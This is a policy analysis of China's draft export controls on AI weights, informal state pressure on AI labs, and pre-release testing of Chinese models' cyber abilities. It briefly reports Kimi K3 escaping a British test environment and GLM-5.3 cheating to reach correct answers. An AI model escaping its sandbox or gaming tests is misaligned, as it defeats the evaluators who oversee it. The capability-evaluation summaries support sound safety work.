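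It is unclear whether the prohibition would cover a general-purpose model. According to Akin's summary, the technology must meet specified thresholds and be capable of attacking sensitive systems. Many strong coding models might come close to that description, whatever their developers built them for. Jincheng Tongda & Neal put more weight on intended use, and say that the category may depend on whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for a sensitive setting.

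Under the first reading, MOFCOM could use the malicious-code entry to ban the release of a model with the offensive abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. If the entry instead depends on a model's purpose, the ban would cover a small model that a security company had trained for hacking, but a much more capable general model would probably need only a licence as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. Tencent and Moonshot cut their models' cyber abilities in November, though neither had been publicly ordered to, which suggests that companies took the first, broader reading seriously.

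### Whether first publication is an export

MOFCOM's announcement *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) exempts from the controls AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Greenberg Traurig point out that this exemption cannot cover a first release, because the weights are not public until the developer uploads them.

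A laboratory could still argue that uploading a free file is not an export. China's technology trade regulations define exports as transfers abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A laboratory that releases an open model signs no deal, receives no payment and may not know who any of the recipients are. If it uploads the file to a Chinese platform, it could also argue that it sent nothing abroad, because foreign users downloaded the file themselves.

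The ministry evidently considers open-sourcing an export. It said the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. It also listed open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences, which it would not need if it were not an export. A court might find the laboratory's argument interesting, but few Chinese companies would want to use it to challenge their own regulator.

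The ministry's definition leaves a gap for models trained abroad. If a Chinese company trained a model in a Malaysian data centre, the finished weights would never have been in China, so they could not leave it. But the company would probably have sent its training code from China to Malaysia, and that code is also core technology if the model passes one of the thresholds.

The draft controls would restrict selling access to a model much less than releasing its weights. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the controls on large-model technology do not cover API calls, apps, web access and online software based on restricted models, or "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices. A foreign customer could therefore use a Chinese model to look for vulnerabilities without its developer needing a licence under the large-model entry. That is reasonable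 if the aim is to stop technology transfer, since the developer keeps the weights and can cut the customer off. It offers less protection against misuse, and that protection would depend on how closely the developer monitored its customers.

Nobody has defined "lightweight". If the word covers a compressed version of a restricted model, a developer might claim the exemption for an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the label, because what matters is the technology they deliver.

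### Whether officials could refuse an automatic licence

The ordinary licence for restricted technology was plainly designed for deals between companies. Before serious negotiations begin, the exporter applies to the local commerce bureau, which has 30 business days to review the plan with the local science and technology authorities. If they approve, the exporter may negotiate and sign a contract, and MOFCOM then has 15 business days to decide on the final permit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these steps for solar companies, but the steps apply to restricted technology in general. A laboratory publishing weights has nobody to negotiate with and no contract to submit. Without a simpler procedure, the rules would make lawful open release of a large model almost impossible.

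The automatic licence is meant to solve this. MOFCOM said that for open-source AI and several other cases, companies could "basically" (基本) export as soon as they file (即报即出). The English version in Global Times said that exports could "proceed upon registration", without the qualification. "Basically" leaves room for exceptions, which would matter to a company planning a release.

Chinese trade law already used the term "automatic licence" for a permit covering goods that anyone may trade freely but whose movement the ministry wants to monitor. The Foreign Trade Law, as it stood before its December 2025 revision, required the ministry to grant the permit to any trader who applied before clearing customs. If the new licence works the same way, officials would learn of each release but could not lawfully refuse one that qualified.

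However, the draft classes the technology as restricted, and the ministry normally has discretion over restricted exports. Greenberg Traurig notes that the ministry has yet to define the procedure and eligibility criteria. It has already attached a risk condition in another case, where companies deploying a restricted model abroad may get an automatic licence if the risk is relatively controllable, for instance on their own cloud servers. Publishing weights is about the least controllable way to send a model abroad, so if officials applied the same condition to open source, they could refuse whenever they liked.

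Officials could probably refuse the application, but they would have to break a prominent public promise. It would be easier to say that the model contained prohibited technology, because none of the special procedures apply to the prohibited list. Telling the company privately not to apply would be easier still.

The automatic licence also weakens the entry on vulnerability discovery. According to Akin, the draft extends the special procedures to restricted AI technology in general, including tools that find software flaws. A company might need an ordinary licence to sell such a tool to one foreign bank, but could get an automatic one to give it to everyone on the internet, even though the sale would be easier to supervise. The ministry may close this gap when it writes the criteria.

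### What companies have to do already

Only the registration requirement is in force. It began on the day of the announcement, when it also covered exports already under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministry required registration while a draft was still open for comment.

Companies must register in four situations: when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, when they license technology from China for use abroad, when a foreign party takes ownership or control of the technology, and when MOFCOM specifically requires registration. A public upload best fits the licensing situation. Many Chinese models carry MIT or Apache licences, which permit anyone in the world to use the files, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of this kind of export.

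The registration details fit an upload poorly. The exporter has to give the recipient's basic information, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the export. For weights on Hugging Face, the recipient could be anyone, the destination anywhere and the use anything, and the expected value would be zero. Only the space for exports made without a contract seems to suit an upload.

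In practice, the ministry appears to expect companies to register open releases. Six days after the announcement, the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, in a report carried by ITHome. The report mentioned open-source releases and overseas licensing together, so it does not prove that each company registered an upload. It is still the best public evidence on the point, and it shows that registration can take only a few days.

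The announcement requires companies to register before they export, but it sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal. On its face, a laboratory could register and publish the weights on the same day, without waiting for permission. MOFCOM said that it wanted to understand the demand for exports, improve its management and guard against potential risks. Companies use the form to notify officials of a coming release and to describe the technology, its use and its secrecy grade. The form does not state any requirement to report how well the model performs in tests for cyberattacks or weapons.

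Even so, advance notice is useful to a government that has other ways to stop a release. Officials who read a worrying description could call the company before it uploads the model. But they would get no notice of a model if its developer decided it fell below every threshold.

### Kimi K3 under the proposed rules

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, almost three months before the announcement. The draft would not cover those weights because they are already public. It would still cover any training code or checkpoints that Moonshot has kept private.

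If Moonshot released K3 for the first time under the proposed catalogue, it would need a licence. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the limit of 2 trillion. It would probably also meet the rank test, since it had reached the top of a front-end coding leaderboard before the full weights were available. The compute test would not apply, since no Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations.

Because Moonshot was publishing the weights, it could then ask for an automatic licence. Officials would have a reason to examine the release more closely only if someone raised the cyber entries. K3's escape from a British test environment would give some grounds for raising them, because it resembles one of the abilities in the prohibited entry. But the model would also have to meet the performance thresholds for malicious code, and someone would have to measure its performance before the upload.

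The release of K3's successor gives some idea of how the interim system works. Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 21 November. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world by number of parameters, so it must be at least as large as K3 and well over the proposed limit. The article did not mention registration, but the ministry is unlikely to have objected to the release, since the Communist Party's own newspaper presented it as a sign of China's lead in open source.

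### A smaller model that might pass unnoticed

Now take a hypothetical model with 1.5 trillion parameters in total, of which 50 billion are active for each token. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens of public text and code. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (5×10^10) × (4×10^13) = 1.2×10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the threshold. Any reinforcement learning after the main training run would add to the total, but it would need more than seven times the main run's computation to reach the threshold. The model is also below the size limit.

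Suppose a model trained on public data is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The draft's data entries don't apply to it. If the company publishes the weights on the day it announces the model, the model has no public ranking yet, so any entry that relies on one doesn't apply either. That leaves the cyber entries and possibly the one on agents, which has thresholds for how well a system plans tasks and operates other software.

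The company has to decide whether its model meets those thresholds. If it runs the relevant benchmarks and finds the model good enough at discovering vulnerabilities, it needs a licence, but it can seek an automatic one because the release is open source. If it never runs them, it may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to register. The draft would clearly forbid the release only if the model met the malicious-code entry and officials read that entry as covering general-purpose models.

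The draft is therefore most certain to catch large, well-known models that officials would have heard of anyway. The ministry might well learn about a model of 1.5 trillion parameters from the press, but a model a hundredth of that size could escape attention much more easily.

### No test for biological weapons

None of the 23 AI entries restricts a model based on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The draft covers methods for making pathogens more dangerous only as laboratory technology, under biomedicine.

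An official determined to stop a model that taught these methods could try to use the pathogen entry. The announcement includes an exemption for public-domain technology under AI but not under pathogens, so a developer could not simply reply that its model had learned everything from published papers. But the same reading would make it illegal to send some old virology journals abroad, so officials would have to explain why a model was different. Their case would be stronger if tests showed that the model helped people much more than the papers did.

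If the ministry added an entry for models with biological abilities, it could define those abilities by benchmark results, as the draft already does for vulnerability discovery.

### After the comment period

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described Announcement No. 48 as a consultation draft, so the ministry had apparently not finished the catalogue by then. Earlier revisions took longer. The ministry published the draft of its July 2025 revision that January, and the revision before it took almost twelve months. At that pace, the new entries might not become law until well into 2027, although officials moved much faster over TikTok.

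The ministry invited comments on the technologies, thresholds, control policies and special procedures, so any of the provisions that matter most for open weights may change in the final rules.

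## Travel controls, investor screening and other informal pressure

Officials can stop a release before the export catalogue becomes law by calling a laboratory's founder and telling him not to publish. They already give AI companies instructions about foreign travel and foreign investment in much the same way. Outsiders know of most of these instructions only from unnamed sources. Apart from the commerce ministry's talks with companies in July 2026, none of the instructions described here concerned the publication of weights, but they show roughly how far the state can intervene in a private laboratory without publishing an order.

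### From travel advice to required approval

At the end of February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, according to Timsina's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). They also feared that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* says they had in mind Canada's 2018 arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at American request. It adds that people who did travel had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned.

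According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advised AI executives about travel to the US, but there was no official ban.

In March 2025 The Information, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek, reported that the company's executives had forbidden some of the employees who develop its models to travel abroad freely. NDTV, summarising the article, said that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said that nobody had confirmed who ordered the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they covered. The state may have asked for them, but a company whose researchers had just become famous would also have had commercial reasons to keep them at home.

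The state's role was much clearer by 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some people at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The Straits Times, which carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, said some engineers previously had to tell the authorities about their trips but did not always need permission. The sources were again unnamed, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to requests for comment.

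Accounts of this change differ. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, says that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and that the distinction was blurred in practice. But the version of the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes a requirement for official approval, and mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises. The approval requirement is therefore better supported than the claim that passport collection had spread across the industry.

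The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said that Beijing extended the restrictions in September to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now needed approval even for short trips. It said officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time.

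Bloomberg's sources said in May that the authorities chose these people by their importance to the country, and not just by seniority or employer. To do that, officials need to know who does the important work in each laboratory. They would therefore probably know whom to call if they wanted to halt a release, even if they knew little about the model.

### Investors and recruits

The Information's March 2025 article also cited two other unnamed people who said that the government of Zhejiang province, where High-Flyer has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Unlike the travel restrictions inside the company, this screening was clearly done by officials. NDTV described it as a direct government role in deciding who could invest. That goes further than screening meetings, although few investors would put money into a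 company whose founder they could not meet.

A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek may have turned down an invitation from the same province. In February 2025 Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, held a symposium for local technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree, but DeepSeek did not attend. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) argues that officials would hardly have left the company out and that it more likely declined. This is a guess based on the guest list, and even if it is right, skipping a symposium is much less risky for a founder than publishing a model after an official has told him not to.

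National agencies later intervened in AI companies' fundraising too. The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 the state planning agency (NDRC) and several other bodies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to reject American capital unless they had clearance. Beijing also signalled that companies incorporated offshore would find it harder to get approval to list shares in China, and Moonshot was considering moving its incorporation back to the mainland. A start-up that publishes its models for free depends heavily on investors, so an agency that can hold up a funding round can put a lot of pressure on it.

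In June 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told prospective investors that they must promise not to poach its employees, according to a CNBC report summarised in Ground News' *‘No poaching’ our people, China's AI behemoth DeepSeek reportedly tells investors*. DeepSeek had already lost key researchers, and other Chinese technology giants were competing for engineers. The state may well have welcomed the condition, but these pressures are enough to explain it without supposing that the state asked for it.

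### The Manus case

The Manus case shows how private pressure and a formal order can work together. Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research. It began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December it agreed to be bought by Meta, reportedly for about $2 billion. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with China's rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

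In March the NDRC summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore, where they were based, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* adds that no charges had been brought and that Meta said the deal fully complied with the law. The founders could still travel within China, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*, which notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

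On 27 April the NDRC published an order prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* describes the statement as one line long. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order gave no explanation and referred to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity, as if to show that incorporation in Singapore would not put the business beyond Beijing's reach.

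The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for national security. According to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, Beijing had never publicly used this mechanism before. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, more cautiously calls it probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under rules that took effect in 2021. The office issued the order even though Manus had already left China.

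The parties complied. Manus said on 11 August that it would soon be independent again. A few days later, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban now that the company had cancelled the sale, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Manus announced on 1 September that the separation was complete, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The timing suggests that officials used the exit ban as leverage, but it would also fit an ordinary investigation in which officials kept two witnesses in the country until the matter was settled. The founders would have felt the same pressure either way.

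Beijing prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus about four months after it was announced, and the companies took another four months to separate. That was slow, but an acquisition can be reversed, unlike the publication of weights. Manus even told some users that it had to delete data they had generated since Meta took over, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

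### A written rule for exit bans

The State Council, China's cabinet, has since given officials a clearer rule for restricting travel in its regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In the translation published by Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 6 requires the authorities to give written reasons but lets them withhold notice where it could affect national security.

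Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about whether Article 4 requires a violation. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, say that it does and that officials may not restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC (2026) reads it as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there may be a threat to national security, even without a breach of export rules. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, since the article begins with a citizen who "violates" the rules. If they are right, Article 4 does not authorise the approval system that Bloomberg described, in which officials select people for their importance without accusing them of anything. In that case, the system either has another legal basis or has no published one.

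The regulation could also apply to releasing weights, although nobody seems to have used it that way. The commerce ministry treats open release as an export, and since October 2026 it has required companies to register exports of listed AI technology. A founder who published a listed model without registering it would arguably have broken a technology export rule, and the ministry could then try to bar him from leaving the country. Founders might consider that risk when deciding whether to ignore a warning.

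### How guidance works without an order

Informal guidance usually begins with a call or a summons to a meeting. Officials describe a concern and suggest what the company should do. They may put nothing in writing, so the company has no decision to appeal and reporters have no document to quote. The company then changes its plans and either gives its own reason or gives none.

Informal and formal pressure can overlap. China's Data Security Law, for example, allows regulators to summon a company for talks when its handling of data poses a significant risk, and to require it to correct the problem. Officials can hold such talks without publishing what they said. The NDRC questioned the Manus founders at a meeting that ended, according to the Financial Times, with a ban on their leaving the country.

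Companies comply because they will need the state for other things, and publishing one model a month early is seldom worth putting those at risk. A laboratory may want approval for its next chatbot, contracts with ministries, access to scarce chips, permission to raise foreign money and eventually a stock-market listing, and its founder may want to attend a conference abroad. An official who asks for a delay does not have to threaten any of these, because the founder already knows that the authorities can make any of them difficult.

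This pressure is strongest on a company that plans to stay in business in China. It would be weaker on a small research group that had no product, needed no licence and wanted to publish a single striking model. Its members could still lose their university jobs or their freedom to travel.

Officials also benefit from not putting an order in writing. They can drop a mistaken request, and they don't have to explain publicly why a government that praises open source has blocked a release. If an official asked a laboratory to postpone an upload, the company might announce that it needed more time for testing. Outsiders would see a delay, and if permission never came, they might eventually conclude that the company had decided to sell access instead. The lack of any publicly known halt is therefore weak evidence that officials have never asked for one. An unexplained delay is not proof of a secret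 halt either. When companies altered or withheld models in the autumn of 2026, they may have been following instructions or guessing what officials wanted.

### Ant Group's suspended listing

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, days before trading was due to begin in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November. Ant expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history, and investors had already placed their orders.

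On 24 October Ma had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives for talks, and the authorities published draft rules on online lending that threatened an important part of Ant's business. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. It cited the talks and the changing regulatory environment, and said Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. The Hong Kong listing stopped the same day.

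Officials suspended the listing one day after a meeting, even though the cancellation embarrassed two stock exchanges and upset investors in China and abroad. A government willing to accept those consequences could presumably stop a laboratory from uploading a model's weights, which would disappoint programmers but would not require billions of dollars in refunds.

However, Ant needed the exchanges' consent to list its shares, and once the Shanghai exchange withdrew its consent, trading could not begin there. The listing date was also public. A laboratory can publish weights by itself on a foreign platform, without announcing a date first. The Ant case is good evidence that the state can move within days against a famous company once leaders have decided to act, but it is weaker evidence about a release that officials first hear of on the day it happens.

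### What each kind of pressure can do to a release

The reported measures control different things, and only a direct instruction to the company bears on the upload itself.

| Measure | Who imposed it in the reported cases | What it controls | Use in stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice and approval | Government agencies | Where important staff go | Keeps decision-makers within reach |
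| Holding passports | DeepSeek's parent company; state involvement unclear | Whether employees can leave | Very little |
| Exit ban | Central authorities, in the Manus case | A particular person's ability to leave China | A threat before the upload, or a punishment after it |
| Investor screening | Zhejiang officials; later the NDRC and other agencies | Who can fund the company | Slow financial pressure |
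| Summons or call | The NDRC and the commerce ministry, among others | Whatever officials ask the company to change | Can stop the upload if it comes in time |

Travel controls keep people and their knowledge in China. They involve no review of the model, and an engineer without a passport can upload weights as easily as anyone else. Officials can consistently stop a researcher from flying to California while letting his company release its model to everyone there, because the researcher knows things the weights do not reveal, such as how the company prepared its data, which experiments failed and what it plans to build next. The controls are therefore stronger evidence of Beijing's wish to protect its technological position than of its view of dangerous models.

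These measures are still relevant to a halt because they show that officials have access to these companies and can pressure the people who run them. When the NDRC summoned the Manus founders, both men went to Beijing although they were based in Singapore. A founder who lives in Hangzhou and needs approval for his next trip abroad is easier to reach. The controls could also work against Beijing in the long run. Bloomberg noted that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Officials would have much less influence over a laboratory those engineers started abroad.

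### When pressure would come too late

Officials may have very little time to tell a company not to publish. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes if stored at four bits per parameter. Uploading it at one gigabit per second would take a little over three hours. A developer can also upload the files privately in advance and make them public later by changing one setting.

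Officials often have warning before a release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before it released the full weights, and commercial laboratories generally want publicity for an important model. The commerce ministry's registration requirement should now give it notice of the largest releases, but if officials learn only a model's size and coding test scores, they may see no reason to call the laboratory.

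The threat of punishment has the same weakness. It can deter a founder who knows, or perhaps only suspects, that officials would object, but not one who sincerely believes that the model is harmless and has heard nothing from the government. Moonshot published K3's weights in the same month that Reuters reported the commerce ministry's talks with other companies, and evidently did not take those talks as a general instruction to stop.

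Agencies could also disagree about whether to intervene. The commerce ministry might want to hold back a model that the NDRC considered useful to industry, while provincial officials might be reluctant to damage their most famous local company. The internet regulator might already have approved the company's chatbot and see no problem. Chinese agencies can coordinate when the matter is important enough. Four financial regulators acted together in the Ant case, and in the Manus case the NDRC completed a process that the commerce ministry had publicly begun. But they had months to deal with Manus. If a release were a few days away and experts disagreed about the danger, a company that received no clear instruction would probably go ahead.

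## Whether tests would show the danger before release

Officials can stop a dangerous release in time only if someone has tested the model for dangerous abilities and told a person who can act. China has institutions that can run such tests, but it is much less clear whether they get models early enough or whether a bad result would reach the right ministry.

### Who tests Chinese models

Only the developer is certain to have the model before release. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously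 said publicly that it was delaying an open release for safety reasons.

Z.ai chose to run these tests and what to say about them. A less careful company could run fewer tests, or keep an alarming result to itself. Even DeepSeek leaves the judgement to its own ethics committee, and the commerce ministry's registration form doesn't ask for test results, so the state depends heavily on what developers volunteer. The agencies that question chatbots for the internet regulator do so before public launch, but they are looking for forbidden content.

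Several Chinese institutions test for the relevant dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment covering seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at which a developer should suspend work on a model or stop offering it. None of the models tested crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had passed the yellow line. These models were already in use, so the results came too late to affect their release. The laboratory also builds its own models, which it can test at any stage.

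Concordia AI helped write the framework behind that assessment. In November 2025 it launched a monitoring platform that tracked about 50 models from 15 companies for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform is useful for tracking how risks change between model generations. But Concordia tests models once they are available, and as a private organisation it can only publish a warning or contact officials it knows.

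The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American government institutes that test AI. It is a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and a research academy under the industry ministry. In its early months it represented China in international discussions more than it tested models. One of its members could easily get a warning to the industry ministry, but that ministry has no clear power over the publication of weights.

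Neither the filing rules nor the draft export controls give any of these bodies the right to examine a model before release, or require them to report a dangerous one. Private arrangements may exist, since a ministry that can summon a founder can also ask for access to an unreleased model, and neither side would have to make that public.

### What two foreign governments found in Kimi K3

The Chinese government can also read other governments' test results. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot opened to users on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

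One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a known flaw and measures how far it gets in turning the flaw into a working attack. Crashing the program is an easy stage, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, in which attackers run whatever code they like on the target. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June. But K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

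The evaluators also gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. A real network might be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

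K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what those models could do.

The assessment showed that releasing K3's weights would give attackers something new, because K3 beat GLM-5.2, which they could already download, on both tests. K3 was well behind the best American models, and an official who read the assessment on 23 July might have found that reassuring. But attackers could not download those models, so the comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful for deciding whether to publish weights.

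The assessment was also narrow. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the evaluators could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They did not test it for biological risk. They could test K3 before its weights came out only because Moonshot opened the service first. Z.ai gave them no such chance with GLM-5.2, whose weights it published on 16 June. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators downloaded the model from Hugging Face and finished on 8 July, about three weeks after the release and too late to inform any decision about it.

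### How far open models are behind

AISI estimates how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

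On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags. Its V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

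Other measures produce different estimates. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in overall capability. Epoch AI has estimated that open models in general are about four months behind, using an index that combines many benchmarks, most of which are unrelated to attacks or weapons.

These averages help with planning, but officials can't use them to predict when a particular danger will arrive. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Adding four months gives August and adding eight gives December, so an official who relied on the longer estimate could have prepared four months late. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump seen in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Progress comes in jumps, and a jump in one skill may barely move the average.

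Chinese models may not be behind at all in some skills. In November the Israeli company A Security tested models on finding flaws it had planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI also found 86% per run. A Security did not include Mythos Preview, and finding planted flaws in a small web application is very different from attacking a power grid. Still, a government that assumed Chinese models were six months behind in everything would have been wrong about this skill.

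### What it would take to match Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful yardstick for dangerous cyber capability because its developer, Anthropic, thought it too risky for general release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain the company's concern in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into something usable, such as a way to read memory that should be off limits, and usually has to combine several of these to carry out a full attack. Mythos Preview could do both, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues call a step change from earlier models.

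An open model would have matched Mythos Preview if it turned the same flaws into complete attacks about as often, and could also find unknown flaws in well-defended software, link them together, and carry a long attack across many machines. It would have to do all this with no more expert help than Mythos Preview needs.

GLM-5.3 passes part of this test. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference, 12% against 14%, is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 also spent a day working on a browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and combined previously unknown flaws into a working exploit. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit after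 eight hours of work, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in API charges. These results weaken the argument that a model is of little use to attackers without a highly skilled team, although professional researchers still supervised the work.

The evidence on long attacks is weaker. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks based on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

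AISI's tests allow a more direct comparison. Digital Today reports that on AISI's hardest set of short tasks, Mythos Preview solved 68.6% and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%. An open model that solved about 70% under the same limits would be close to both. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems when AISI tested GPT-5.5. An open model that completed it would give officials responsible for power and water more reason to worry than one that only matched Mythos Preview.

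So GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for one browser engine, but had not been shown to match it across a whole attack. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test such models, so its results need an independent check. CAISI provided one on 17 September, estimating that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier in cyber capability. That fits Anthropic's finding fairly well, since Mythos Preview had appeared about four months before GLM-5.3 and was no longer the newest American model by August.

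All these outside results came after Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI's followed about three weeks later and Irregular's about two months later. But Z.ai had publicly described the model's abilities two weeks before the release, which gave officials in Beijing a reason to ask for its test results and time to read them. Either they did not ask, or what they learned did not worry them enough to stop the release.

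### Why biological danger is harder to measure

A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see within minutes whether it works. Nobody can safely check a model's advice on a dangerous pathogen by making the pathogen, so testers have to rely on substitutes.

The simplest substitute is to ask sensitive questions and see whether the model answers. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only compliance and detail, not accuracy, and a detailed wrong answer might set an attacker back by months. The results are therefore good evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but weak evidence about how much it could help an attacker.

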